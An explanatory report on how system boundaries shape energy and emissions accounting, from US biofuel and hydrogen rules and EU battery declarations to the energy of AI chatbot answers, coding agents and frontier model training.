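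The lack of data was a real obstacle, but the government did little to remove it. ERDA's planning office budgeted $672,000 for net energy studies over fiscal years 1976 and 1977. That would have been less than 0.02% of the research programme's spending over those years if the programme had cost $2 billion a year, as the $20 billion estimate implies. A few divisions paid for their own studies, though the solar division cancelled its contract because it was unhappy with the contractor's work. In 1982 the department refused to collect the uniform data and build the database that GAO had asked for.

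Lack of will therefore seems the best explanation for the failure after 1977, although the department had some reason to be reluctant. Opponents of the method had told Canfield that its problems would never be fully solved and that prices reflect more of what matters than energy does. Even supporters conceded that the method made importing oil look extremely attractive, just a few years after an embargo. These supporters wanted net energy to supplement economic analysis, for instance as a warning when a technology's ratio was falling or close to 1.

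The department also neglected other criteria. GAO's *Analysis of the Energy Research and Development Budget Proposal Process* (November 1982) found that neither the department nor the White House budget office systematically applied criteria to set priorities among research programmes. Officials seldom documented the reasons for their judgements. The department would therefore probably have ignored a net energy requirement even if the boundary had been perfectly defined, especially as section 5(a)(5) set no deadline and did not require anyone to publish the results. However, GAO favoured the method and wrote about the department's motives as a critic.

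### An easy test for biofuel plants

In 1980 Congress passed a much narrower rule, which is now in the US Code under *General Biomass Energy Development*. A biofuel plant could receive federal aid only if the motor fuel used in the plant contained no more energy than the biofuel produced there. Officials could check this without tracing energy through the whole economy.

The test left out coal, natural gas and electricity, as well as the diesel that farmers burned to grow the crop. A coal-fired distillery could therefore pass even if it used more energy than it produced. That was reasonable if the aim was to save petrol. The power to grant new aid under these rules expired in 1984.

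### Corn ethanol and the fuel law of 2007

Corn ethanol's EROI is so close to 1 that the way analysts count a by-product can determine whether they find a net energy gain or loss. Distillers ferment the starch in the corn and sell what remains as animal feed, so analysts must decide how much of the energy input to allocate to the feed. Farrell and colleagues (2006), in *Ethanol Can Contribute to Energy and Environmental Goals*, adjusted six earlier analyses to a common boundary. They concluded that the studies showing a net energy loss had wrongly ignored the feed and had used some obsolete data. The Swiss solar dispute ten years later also involved old data and a disputed boundary.

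With those corrections, ethanol showed a net energy gain of about 20%, according to Grist's *Ethanol decent on efficiency but not on greenhouse gases, study finds*. David Pimentel, a Cornell scientist whose studies had questioned ethanol's energy efficiency, objected that the calculation left out farm machinery and overvalued the feed.

That summer, Hill, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Environmental, economic, and energetic costs and benefits of biodiesel and ethanol biofuels*, counted farm machinery, buildings and even the energy used by workers' households, and still found that corn ethanol returned about 25% more energy than it took to make. But they acknowledged that almost all of that gain came from the energy credit for animal feed. Without the credit, the EROI would fall from 1.25 to roughly 1. Pimentel's point about machinery therefore mattered less than his point about the feed.

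Other critics thought break-even was the wrong test. Cleveland, Hall and Herendeen (2006), in *Energy Returns on Ethanol Production*, argued that a fuel's energy return must compete with that of its rivals. They estimated that the US economy invested about 10 quads of energy a year (a quad is roughly an exajoule, or 10¹⁸ joules) to obtain about 90 quads of net energy, mostly from fossil fuels. Getting the same net energy from corn ethanol, at an EROI of 1.2 to 1.6, would require investing 145 to 500 quads. In a letter printed beside theirs, Nathan Hagens, Robert Costanza and Kenneth Mulder applied the same reasoning to land. At an EROI of 1.2, producers must make 6 MJ of ethanol to gain 1 MJ, so an acre that yields 360 gallons contributes only 60 gallons' worth of net energy.

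A common boundary also could not resolve every dispute about the facts. For ethanol made from woody plant material instead of corn, Pimentel and Tad Patzek had calculated an energy return of 0.69, while other estimates for near-term technology ranged from 4.4 to 8.3. The main reason for the gap, according to another of the letters, was that Pimentel and Patzek assumed a distillery would buy more than 25 MJ of energy for each litre of ethanol, more than the litre contains. Other analysts assumed it would buy none because it could burn lignin, a part of the plant left over from the process.

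In December 2007 Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which expanded a requirement to use biofuels from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022 (GAO, *Biofuels*, 2009). To count towards the total, fuel from a new plant had to have life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions at least 20% below those of the petrol or diesel it replaced. This rule covered emissions rather than energy, but the problem of deciding what to count was much the same. Liska and Cassman (2008), in *Towards Standardization of Life-Cycle Metrics for Biofuels*, warned that inconsistent boundaries were preventing fair comparisons and that the coming regulations would need standard methods.

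Congress defined the life cycle as everything from growing or extracting the raw material to using the finished fuel. The definition also included significant indirect emissions, such as those from changes in land use. When distillers buy corn that would have fed animals, the price of corn rises, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest to grow more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide which indirect emissions were significant and how to estimate them.

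Most of the dispute was over land use. Two months after the Act passed, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated that corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over 30 years instead of cutting them by 20%, and that it would take 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing land. Hertel and Tyner report that later studies generally found much lower indirect emissions. They also note that the early studies relied on simulations because biofuel production was still too small to observe its effect on global land use.

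As with energy payback, the result depended on the period counted, because the emissions from clearing land come first and the savings follow year by year. In its 2009 draft rule, the EPA estimated that ethanol from a typical new gas-fired plant would produce 5% more emissions than petrol over 30 years, but 16% fewer over 100 years if later emissions were given less weight. For the final rule in 2010, the EPA used 30 years and newer data, and estimated that ethanol from efficient new plants would produce 21% fewer emissions than petrol, slightly more than the reduction the law required.

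The estimates are too imprecise for such a fine distinction. In later simulations, the uncertainty in land-use emissions was about 20 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per MJ of fuel in either direction. Petrol emits about 93 grams per MJ over its life cycle, so the 20% saving required by law is about 19 grams. Congress also exempted existing plants from the threshold, and these made most of the country's corn ethanol.

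The rule worked as an administrative procedure, because companies know which fuels qualify and the EPA can assess new ones by the same method. But the rule did not settle whether corn ethanol is better for the climate than petrol. The National Research Council's review of the policy, *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2011), called claims that a biofuel pollutes less than petrol "by themselves meaningless and often misleading" unless they come with the goal and scope of the study.

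### The US hydrogen tax credit

Congress reused the 2007 definition in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act created a tax credit for clean hydrogen, but it set a narrower boundary. This boundary, called well-to-gate, ends where the hydrogen leaves the plant, so emissions from transporting the hydrogen or liquefying it for shipping do not count. Congress also specified the model for the calculation, GREET, developed by Argonne National Laboratory. For each kilogram of hydrogen, producers can receive up to $3 if emissions are below 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, and nothing if they are above 4 kilograms.

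The well-to-gate boundary clearly included the electricity used to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, but the Act did not specify which power plants to attribute it to. Making a kilogram of hydrogen this way takes roughly 50 kWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kWh, that produces 20 kilograms of emissions, five times the limit. If the producer can instead attribute the electricity to a wind farm under contract, the figure is close to zero. The choice of power plant can be worth $3 per kilogram of hydrogen without any physical change at the hydrogen plant.

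In December 2023, the Treasury Department proposed that the clean power had to come from a recently built source, be generated in the same region as the hydrogen plant, and eventually be generated in the same hour the plant used it. Many hydrogen companies thought these conditions would make projects too expensive. Supporters replied that without them, hydrogen plants would take clean power from existing customers, and fossil-fuel plants would make up the difference. In the final rules of January 2025, Treasury kept all three conditions but added exceptions and delayed hourly matching from 2028 to 2030.

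Congress had given Treasury one year to write these rules, but Treasury took almost two and a half. Six months later, Congress changed the deadline for the credit, so that plants must begin construction before 2028 instead of 2033. The accounting rule gives a definite result for each plant, but developers had little time to build under it.

### The EU battery declaration

The European Union's Battery Regulation of 2023 specifies more of the calculation than either American law. Manufacturers of electric-car batteries must declare a carbon footprint for each model from each factory. The boundary includes raw materials, manufacture, distribution and recycling, but generally excludes the battery's use, which manufacturers do not control. EU legislators also chose the functional unit, one kWh of the total energy the battery delivers over its service life.

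When a battery's footprint is declared per kWh delivered, it depends on how long the battery lasts. Suppose a battery causes 4,500 kilograms of emissions and delivers 60 kWh per charge cycle. Its footprint is 75 grams per kWh if it lasts 1,000 cycles and 37.5 grams if it lasts 2,000. A manufacturer could therefore halve the declared footprint by assuming the battery lasts twice as long, so the method also needs a rule for estimating battery life.

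The legislators left such details to the European Commission, which was due to adopt a method by February 2024 and published a draft that April. Electricity was again the main point of dispute. Under the draft, a factory with no direct connection to a clean power source had to count its electricity at the national average for emissions, even if it had contracts for renewable power. This favours factories in countries with clean grids, such as Sweden and France, over those in Poland. Manufacturers that had paid for renewable power objected that doing so would no longer improve their figures. The case for national averages is that renewable power contracts may only reassign existing clean power from one customer to another.

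The first declarations were due in February 2025, or 12 months after the method took effect if that was later. In mid-2025 the Commission still had only a draft of the method, so the earliest possible deadline moved to the second half of 2026. The EU plans to use the declarations to sort batteries into performance classes and later to ban those with the highest footprints, so both steps also depend on the method being finished.

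## How much does the energy of one AI answer depend on what is counted?

AI companies that publish the energy use of a chatbot answer have so far chosen their own system boundaries. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), without explaining what that included. Later that year, Google published its method and two figures for its Gemini chatbot. A typical text prompt used 0.24 Wh when Google counted the whole serving system, and 0.10 Wh by a narrower method.

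Google's data show that counting the equipment around the accelerators raises the energy attributed to an answer by about 70%. How busy the machines are, which model they run and what the user asks for can each change that figure much more. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, energy measurements for the same kind of task differ by a factor of almost 300.

### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

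Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the electricity that Google's data centres used to answer text prompts in the Gemini app in May 2025. They identified every model behind the app, including small supporting models that rank answers or route prompts. They then matched each model to the machines that ran it, recorded the power those machines drew for at least a day, and divided by the number of prompts:

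Energy per prompt = (energy of active machines + energy of idle machines) × PUE / number of prompts

| Layer | Energy per median prompt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle capacity | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 100% |
| Outside networks and user devices | not counted | – |

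The accelerators need a host, the ordinary processors and memory that feed them data. The host used 30% of the energy of Google's active machines, but that share depends on the server's design. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that readings from the GPUs alone missed 41–45% of the energy used by a server with two GPUs and two powerful processors. The missing energy included fans and power supply losses as well as the host.

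Idle capacity means machines that Google keeps running to handle sudden peaks in demand or take over when others fail. An analyst who tests one busy server cannot observe the energy these machines use and has to assume a figure for it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, multiply the total energy of a large service by 1.31 to cover uneven demand, spare machines and networks. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, adopt the same factor and break it down into 8% for uneven demand, 10% for spare machines and 10% for networks. They describe the allowances for demand and spare machines as illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any company's data centres.

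Facility overhead is small at Google, whose data centres have an average PUE of 1.09. The industry average is about 1.56, according to *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026). On the same machines in a data centre of average efficiency, Google's prompt would use about 0.34 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh.

Google excludes the energy used by the internet connection between the user and its data centres because it does not control that connection. Elsworth and colleagues also treat the energy used by the network inside the data centre as negligible for a text prompt, but Oviedo and colleagues make an allowance for it.

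Google's boundary also excludes user devices. A laptop that draws 50 watts uses 0.24 Wh, Google's figure for an answer, in about 17 seconds, so reading an answer may well take more electricity than producing it. Whether to count that energy as AI's depends partly on whether the laptop would have been on anyway.

An analyst must also decide which computations belong to an answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon accounting company Watershed, calls this the workload boundary. A chatbot may run a safety check before the main model starts and another after it finishes. An outside analyst who tests only the main model would miss these checks. Google's energy figure includes supporting models of this kind but leaves out the energy used to train the models and manufacture the machines.

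### Why Google's two figures differ

Elsworth and colleagues calculated the 0.10 Wh figure to imitate earlier benchmarks, which usually test a busy accelerator on its own. They counted only the energy used by accelerators in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

Across all the data centres, the accelerators used 0.14 Wh per prompt. Adding the other layers raises this to 0.24 Wh, a factor of about 1.7. Restricting the sample to the best data centres lowers the accelerator figure to 0.10 Wh, a factor of 1.4. Together, the two factors account for the 2.4-fold gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh. Two companies could therefore count the same layers and still publish different figures because one sampled its busiest machines.

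Busy machines use less energy per answer because an accelerator can process many requests together (batching). When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 to 16 requests a second, the GPUs' power rose only from 662 to 802 watts, while the server produced almost four times as many tokens. The whole server's energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2.

Batching probably explains most of the sixfold difference between two benchmark results for Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights. Elsworth and colleagues report that the results are equivalent to about 1.7 Wh and 0.3 Wh per prompt. Both benchmarks measure mainly the GPUs. The higher result comes from AI Energy Score, which runs one prompt at a time to compare models under the same conditions. A commercial service would rarely operate that way.

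In a 2026 study in *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues conclude that tests and estimates based on such conditions overstate the energy use of large services by a factor of 4 to 20. They simulated busy servers running open models with more than 200 billion weights, and varied the length of the answers, the servers' power and the PUE. The median answer used 0.31 Wh, and half of all answers used 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low estimates, but measurements by Luo and colleagues confirm that batching saves a lot of energy.

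### Published estimates compared

To compare estimates from different sources, Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, built an open database in October 2026. It contains 134 estimates of inference energy from 13 sources, of which 132 give a specific value. For each estimate, Bahi recorded whether the source included five parts of the system:

| Part of the system | Estimates that count it, out of 132 |
|---|---|
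| Accelerators | 127 |
| Host | 112 |
| Facility overhead | 94 |
| Idle capacity | 1 |
| Embodied energy | 0 |

Google's 0.24 Wh is the one estimate that fully counts idle capacity. Another 17 approximate it or count part of it.

Bahi then converted the estimates to a common boundary, which includes the whole server and the facility overhead but not idle capacity or embodied energy:

Corrected energy = f × published energy

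- f = 1.72 if the source counted accelerators but not the host
- f = 1.13 if it counted the host but not the facility overhead
- f = 1 in all other cases

The factor of 1.72 is Google's total divided by the energy of its accelerators, and 1.13 is the median PUE used in the sources. Google's total includes idle machines, which this boundary excludes, so 1.72 is too high. Without them, the factor would be about 1.56. The difference hardly affects the database because Bahi applied 1.72 to only three estimates, applied 1.13 to 19, and left the other 110 unchanged.

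After the correction, 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer still range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. The five that describe either the standard model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a large commercial service in general, range only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. These five include Google's measurement, Altman's figure and the 0.31 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues.

Bahi attributes most of the disagreement between published figures to differences in which parts of the system studies count and which tasks they measure. The database supports the second cause much more than the first. A factor of 1.72 cannot account for a hundredfold spread, which remained after Bahi corrected for the boundary. The lowest estimate is for a small model with 8 billion weights, and the highest dates from 2023 and relies on early assumptions about ChatGPT. Estimates agree mainly when they describe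 a similar model doing a similar task on busy machines.

Bahi's own sensitivity test supports the same conclusion. The database's reference value for a short answer is 0.34 Wh, the median of seven selected estimates. That value stays the same if f is 2 instead of 1.72, if the PUE is 1.09 or 1.27, or if Bahi makes no correction.

But the test is weaker than it looks, since the reference value is stable partly because the most important boundary is unknown. The middle estimate of the seven is Altman's 0.34 Wh, which Bahi leaves unchanged because OpenAI has not stated its boundary. If OpenAI counted only accelerators, the corrected figure would be about 0.58 Wh.

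The database has other limits. Bahi is its only author and describes it as a curated selection, not a systematic review. A single study, by Nidhal Jegham and colleagues, supplies 91 of the 134 estimates. It infers energy from the speed of commercial services and assumptions about their hardware. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that the study gives 1.6 to 2.2 Wh for a medium-length Gemini prompt, at least six times Google's own figure. Part of that gap could come from the study using longer prompts than Google's median prompt, whose length Google has not published. For short answers, Bahi limits the study to three of the seven selected estimates. For answers from reasoning models, the study supplies nine out of ten, so the reference value of 4.7 Wh depends almost entirely on it.

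### Typical prompts and average prompts

Google's published median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is unusual because it is one model's average. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The amount of energy used by prompts to more energy-intensive models does not affect this figure.

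The argument for a median is that a few extreme prompts can distort an average, making it unrepresentative of a typical user. But multiplying a median by the number of prompts does not give Google's total. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the median answer uses 0.31 Wh, yet a billion answers use 0.73 million kWh, or 0.73 Wh each. The allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networks accounts for a factor of 1.31, and the difference between the median and the average accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

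That is as large as the spread among Bahi's five closest estimates. Altman gave an average and Google a median, so their figures may agree partly by coincidence.

The gap grows when people use AI for more varied work. Garland and Heneghan modelled AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students and found that the top 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying the number of prompts people typed by a typical energy figure per prompt would underestimate the university's use by a factor of about 3.4. Part of the shortfall comes from long requests, and part from extra model calls that users never see. These results depend on assumptions about how staff and students use AI, because companies do not give customers the data to check them.

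Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, criticise companies for publishing energy or emissions per prompt without also publishing their total usage or describing a representative prompt. If companies published the total, their choice between a median and an average would matter much less, because anyone could calculate the average by dividing the total by the number of prompts.

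The date also matters. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies nearly 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The figure depends on which model serves the median prompt, so it can also drop sharply when Google moves most users to a smaller model.

### Reasoning models and the energy of a token

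The functional unit matters more for reasoning models because they produce long intermediate steps. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a typical long answer uses 3.91 Wh, about 13 times their figure for an ordinary one. Ebert and colleagues report that in tests by AI Energy Score, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as other models.

One possible solution is to report energy per token instead of per answer. Luo and colleagues tested this by running the same model on competition mathematics problems with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning on, the model used 87 Wh per problem instead of about 50, but it also wrote 75% more tokens, so the energy per token differed by less than 1%. Each problem took far more energy than a chatbot answer because the server worked on only one at a time.

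Energy per token varies much more across kinds of work. The same server used 63 times as much energy per token written when it ran a coding agent as when it answered many chat requests at once. A company that reported one average per token would therefore hide most of the difference between chatbots and agents.

### Agents

An agent is a program in which a model plans a task, runs commands, reads the results and repeats these steps until the task is finished. One request can trigger 5 to more than 50 model calls. At each call, the model processes the instructions, files and earlier results again, so the energy used depends mostly on text that the user never sees.

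Bahi's reference value for one task delegated to an agent is 150 Wh, about 440 times the value for a short answer. It comes from one person's records. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), Zeke Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that they used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290.

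Converting the exact token counts to energy requires an estimate. About 96% of the tokens were stored context, which is text the model had already processed and for which the provider had kept the intermediate results. Rereading it takes less energy than processing new text, but no provider has disclosed how much less. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for it, so Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth of the energy and tested values from 1% to 25%.

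Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, had made a similar estimate in January. Couch started from an outside estimate that a ChatGPT query of about 100,000 tokens takes 40 Wh and used Anthropic's prices to divide the energy between types of token. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) also uses prices but starts from an estimate by Jegham and colleagues that a newer OpenAI model uses 33.8 Wh for a query of about 11,500 tokens. Couch's values per token are therefore much lower. The table applies both sets of values to Hausfather's token counts.

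| Energy per million tokens | Couch | *AgentDecarbonizer* |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 390 Wh | 1,780 Wh |
| Stored context | 39 Wh | 178 Wh |
| Output | 1,950 Wh | 10,670 Wh |
| Result per prompt for Hausfather's use | about 170 Wh | about 780 Wh |

With either set of values, stored context accounts for about 60% of the total. The higher result is far above Hausfather's upper limit of 290 Wh, so his range does not cover all the uncertainty. Couch calls his method "napkin math" and says AI companies should release the data.

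Even with the same assumptions about tokens, a prompt is a poor functional unit for agents. Couch's median session used 41 Wh and included five typed messages, or about 8 Wh per message. Hausfather's prompts used almost 20 times as much, mainly because each one started far more work. He compares counting prompts to counting car trips without measuring their length. Bahi's values for a whole session (321 Wh) and a day of coding (2,150 Wh) are midpoints between Couch's and Hausfather's estimates, which for a session were 41 and about 600 Wh.

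Direct measurements vary even more. Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and measured the energy of the whole server. The average task used about 830 Wh, even though the model had only 27 billion weights. The server handled one task at a time, so its GPUs were nearly idle whenever the agent ran tests or other commands. In a commercial data centre, requests from other users could fill those gaps, so 830 Wh is probably too high for a commercial agent with a model of that size.

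At the other extreme, *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small model running on a laptop used about 3 Wh in a typical failed attempt at a task from the same collection. The model solved fewer than one task in five. If successful attempts used about as much energy as failed ones, the total, including failures, was about 16 Wh per solved task.

Counting only successes can change the result more than any of Google's layers. *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026) calculates the energy per task that an agent completes and a test verifies. In one set, agents succeeded in six of 48 attempts, so the energy per completed task was eight times the energy per attempt. Someone who wants working software would care about the energy per completed task, while a data centre operator planning its power supply needs to know the energy of every attempt.

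The figure also varies between runs of the same task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements by Bai and colleagues in which one run took up to 30 times as many tokens as another. A published figure for agents would therefore need to cover many runs and be reported with the number that succeeded.

No AI company had published such a figure when Bahi compiled the database. Only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral had released figures per query, and Mistral's covered emissions and water instead of energy. Bahi's example of a day's use adds up to 176 Wh for 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one question about a long document, two images and one agent task. The agent task accounts for 85% of the total. The 20 short answers, the only item for which any company has published an energy figure, account for 4%.

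## What counts as the energy of training a frontier model?

The energy figures for chatbot answers leave out the energy used to produce the model. Developers who publish a training figure usually count only the final training run, which produces the weights they release. For Olmo 3, a family of open models, the final runs used 1.95 million kWh, but the whole project used 12.3 million.

An account of training may include any of these activities:

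- the final run, starting with pre-training
- runs that fail, or that engineers restart after a fault
- smaller experiments to test designs, data and settings
- generating synthetic data, which is training material written by AI models
- reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm rewards good answers
- evaluation during and after training
- models that the company trains but never releases

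The well-known claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes came from confusing these activities. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the claim to a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. That study's figure of 284 tonnes was for an automated search through many possible model designs, which developers rarely run. Journalists reported it as the footprint of training a model, although some training runs in the same study emitted only about 12 kilograms. A later calculation with Google's own figures for chips, data centres and electricity gave a result 88 times lower than the 284 tonnes, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*.

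### Open models with published development energy

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit laboratory, has published energy figures for two generations of its models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found that 813 development runs for the earlier OLMo series used 459,000 kWh and the final runs used 913,000 kWh, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

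For Olmo 3, development took a much larger share. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimated each stage's energy from measurements of chip power. Its emissions figures imply about 8.3 million kWh for development and 2.0 million for synthetic data, in addition to the 1.95 million for the final runs.

| Project | Final runs | Whole project | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
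| OLMo | 0.91 million kWh | 1.37 million kWh | 67% |
| Olmo 3 | 1.95 million kWh | 12.3 million kWh | 16% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 1.1 million kWh | about 5 million kWh | about 22% |
| Moshi, without its language model | – | – | under 4% of chip time |

The shares are easier to compare than the totals because the Olmo 3 figures cover whole servers and cooling, the OLMo figures cover chips and cooling, and the Apertus figures cover only the chip modules.

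Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development to the number of training stages, since engineers have to experiment with each one. For Olmo 3, development accounted for 68.5% of the chip time spent on pre-training and more than 91% at every later stage. Reinforcement learning, including experiments, took 17% of all chip time. Post-training the larger reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training its non-reasoning counterpart, mostly because the reasoning model generated long practice answers. But the reasoning model's post-training used only 98,000 kWh, or 7% of the energy used to pre-train the model both versions started from.

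Experiments can take most of the chip time when a design is new, as they did for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 3,534 training runs. Design and tuning took 71% of the chip time, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations (experiments that change one component to test its effect) and safety analyses 11%. Evaluation within the runs took 7.2% of the total, which overlaps with the other categories. For Moshi's more conventional language model, the final run took about 15% of the chip time, close to the share for Olmo 3.

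An account can also include the training of earlier models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model built by training Apertus 1.0 further. Its logged runs took about 1.1 million kWh, but pre-training Apertus 1.0 had taken roughly 5 million kWh. Counting only the new runs makes sense for measuring the energy used by the update, but measuring the energy needed to produce such a model from scratch would require adding the earlier training.

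### How much companies spend on experiments

These projects are tiny by commercial standards, and the largest companies don't publish similar logs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) instead compares spending on final runs with total spending on research and development computation. It uses stock market filings from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

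| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the estimated cost of one family of video models, and falls to 12.2% if that family is excluded from the final runs. The OpenAI estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, and doesn't count preparatory test runs as part of the final run. It may also be out of date, since OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

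The spending shares are a reasonable guide to energy if large companies are similar to Olmo 3's developer. Companies mostly pay for chips by the hour, and Olmo 3's development took 82.2% of chip-hours and 80.9% of chip energy, excluding synthetic data. Denain and Wu warn that chips do fewer operations per dollar in experiments than in final runs, but idle or badly used chips still draw power.

Including experiments can change which of two models required more computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, because the company's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

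### Estimating energy from training compute

Without a meter reading, an analyst can multiply power, running time and PUE, the method described by Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*. If the developer publishes chip-hours, as the Apertus team did, the running time is known. Otherwise the analyst has to work it out from training compute:

Chip-hours = training compute / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

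Energy = chip-hours × power per chip × server overhead × PUE

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for data from memory or from each other.

Olmo 3 provides a check on this number. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pre-trained on 6 trillion tokens, which gives 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training took 1.05 million chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so utilisation was about 31%. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

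According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a known estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more. Suppose xAI used H100 chips at 40% utilisation, and each chip drew 650 watts, as in Olmo 3's pre-training. Morrison and colleagues multiply chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2.

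1. The run takes 5 × 10²⁶ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600), or about 351 million chip-hours.
2. Each chip accounts for 650 × 1.74 × 1.2 watts, or about 1.36 kilowatts.
3. The total is about 480 million kWh.

That is roughly 0.1% of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025, and more than 130 times the highest pre-training figure that Luccioni and colleagues found, 3.5 million kWh for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The result corresponds to about 0.3 × 10¹² operations per joule, less than a third of the round figure used earlier to illustrate the conversion.

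Dividing the final training run's energy by final runs' share of R&D spending gives an estimate that includes experiments. The table uses the highest share, MiniMax's, and the lowest, OpenAI's.

| Utilisation | Final run alone | With experiments, MiniMax's share | With experiments, OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 billion kWh | 1.7 billion kWh | 4.0 billion kWh |
| 40% | 0.48 billion kWh | 2.1 billion kWh | 5.0 billion kWh |
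| 30% | 0.64 billion kWh | 2.8 billion kWh | 6.6 billion kWh |

Including experiments multiplies the result by 4 to 10, while the range of utilisation changes it by a factor of 1.7. The highest figures are probably too high for Grok 4, because using 5.0 billion kWh in a year would require a constant 570 megawatts, and a company that devotes an unusually large share of its chips to one run has a smaller share left for experiments. The method also attributes research energy to each model in proportion to its final run, although some of that research may benefit only later models.

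Using a single utilisation rate is also a simplification. Denain and Wu assume lower rates for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, so a run with a lot of reinforcement learning would use more energy for the same number of FLOP.

For many closed models, even the training compute is a guess. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The plausible range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, a factor of nine, which is as large as the effect of counting experiments. Such estimates are better for showing trends than for ranking companies. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) used Epoch AI's database to estimate the energy use of training runs over a decade and found that it had grown exponentially despite more efficient chips.

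### Spreading training over a model's use

The simplest way to allocate training energy is to divide it by everything the model produces before its developer retires it:

Training energy per answer = training energy / number of answers over the model's service life

Suppose a model with the training energy estimated for Grok 4 gives a billion answers a day.

| Time in service | Final run alone | With experiments |
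|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 Wh per answer | 12–27 Wh per answer |
| 1 year | 1.3 Wh per answer | 5.8–14 Wh per answer |
| 3 years | 0.4 Wh per answer | 1.9–4.6 Wh per answer |

A chatbot uses roughly 0.3 Wh to produce a short answer, so in this example training adds more energy per answer than running the model does, even when spread over three years of use. But the calculation assigns every answer the same share of the training energy. If the model also works as an agent, most of its output may go to long tasks, and dividing the training energy by tokens would assign less of it to a short answer.

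Training's share of the total falls as use grows:

Training share = T / (T + N × e)

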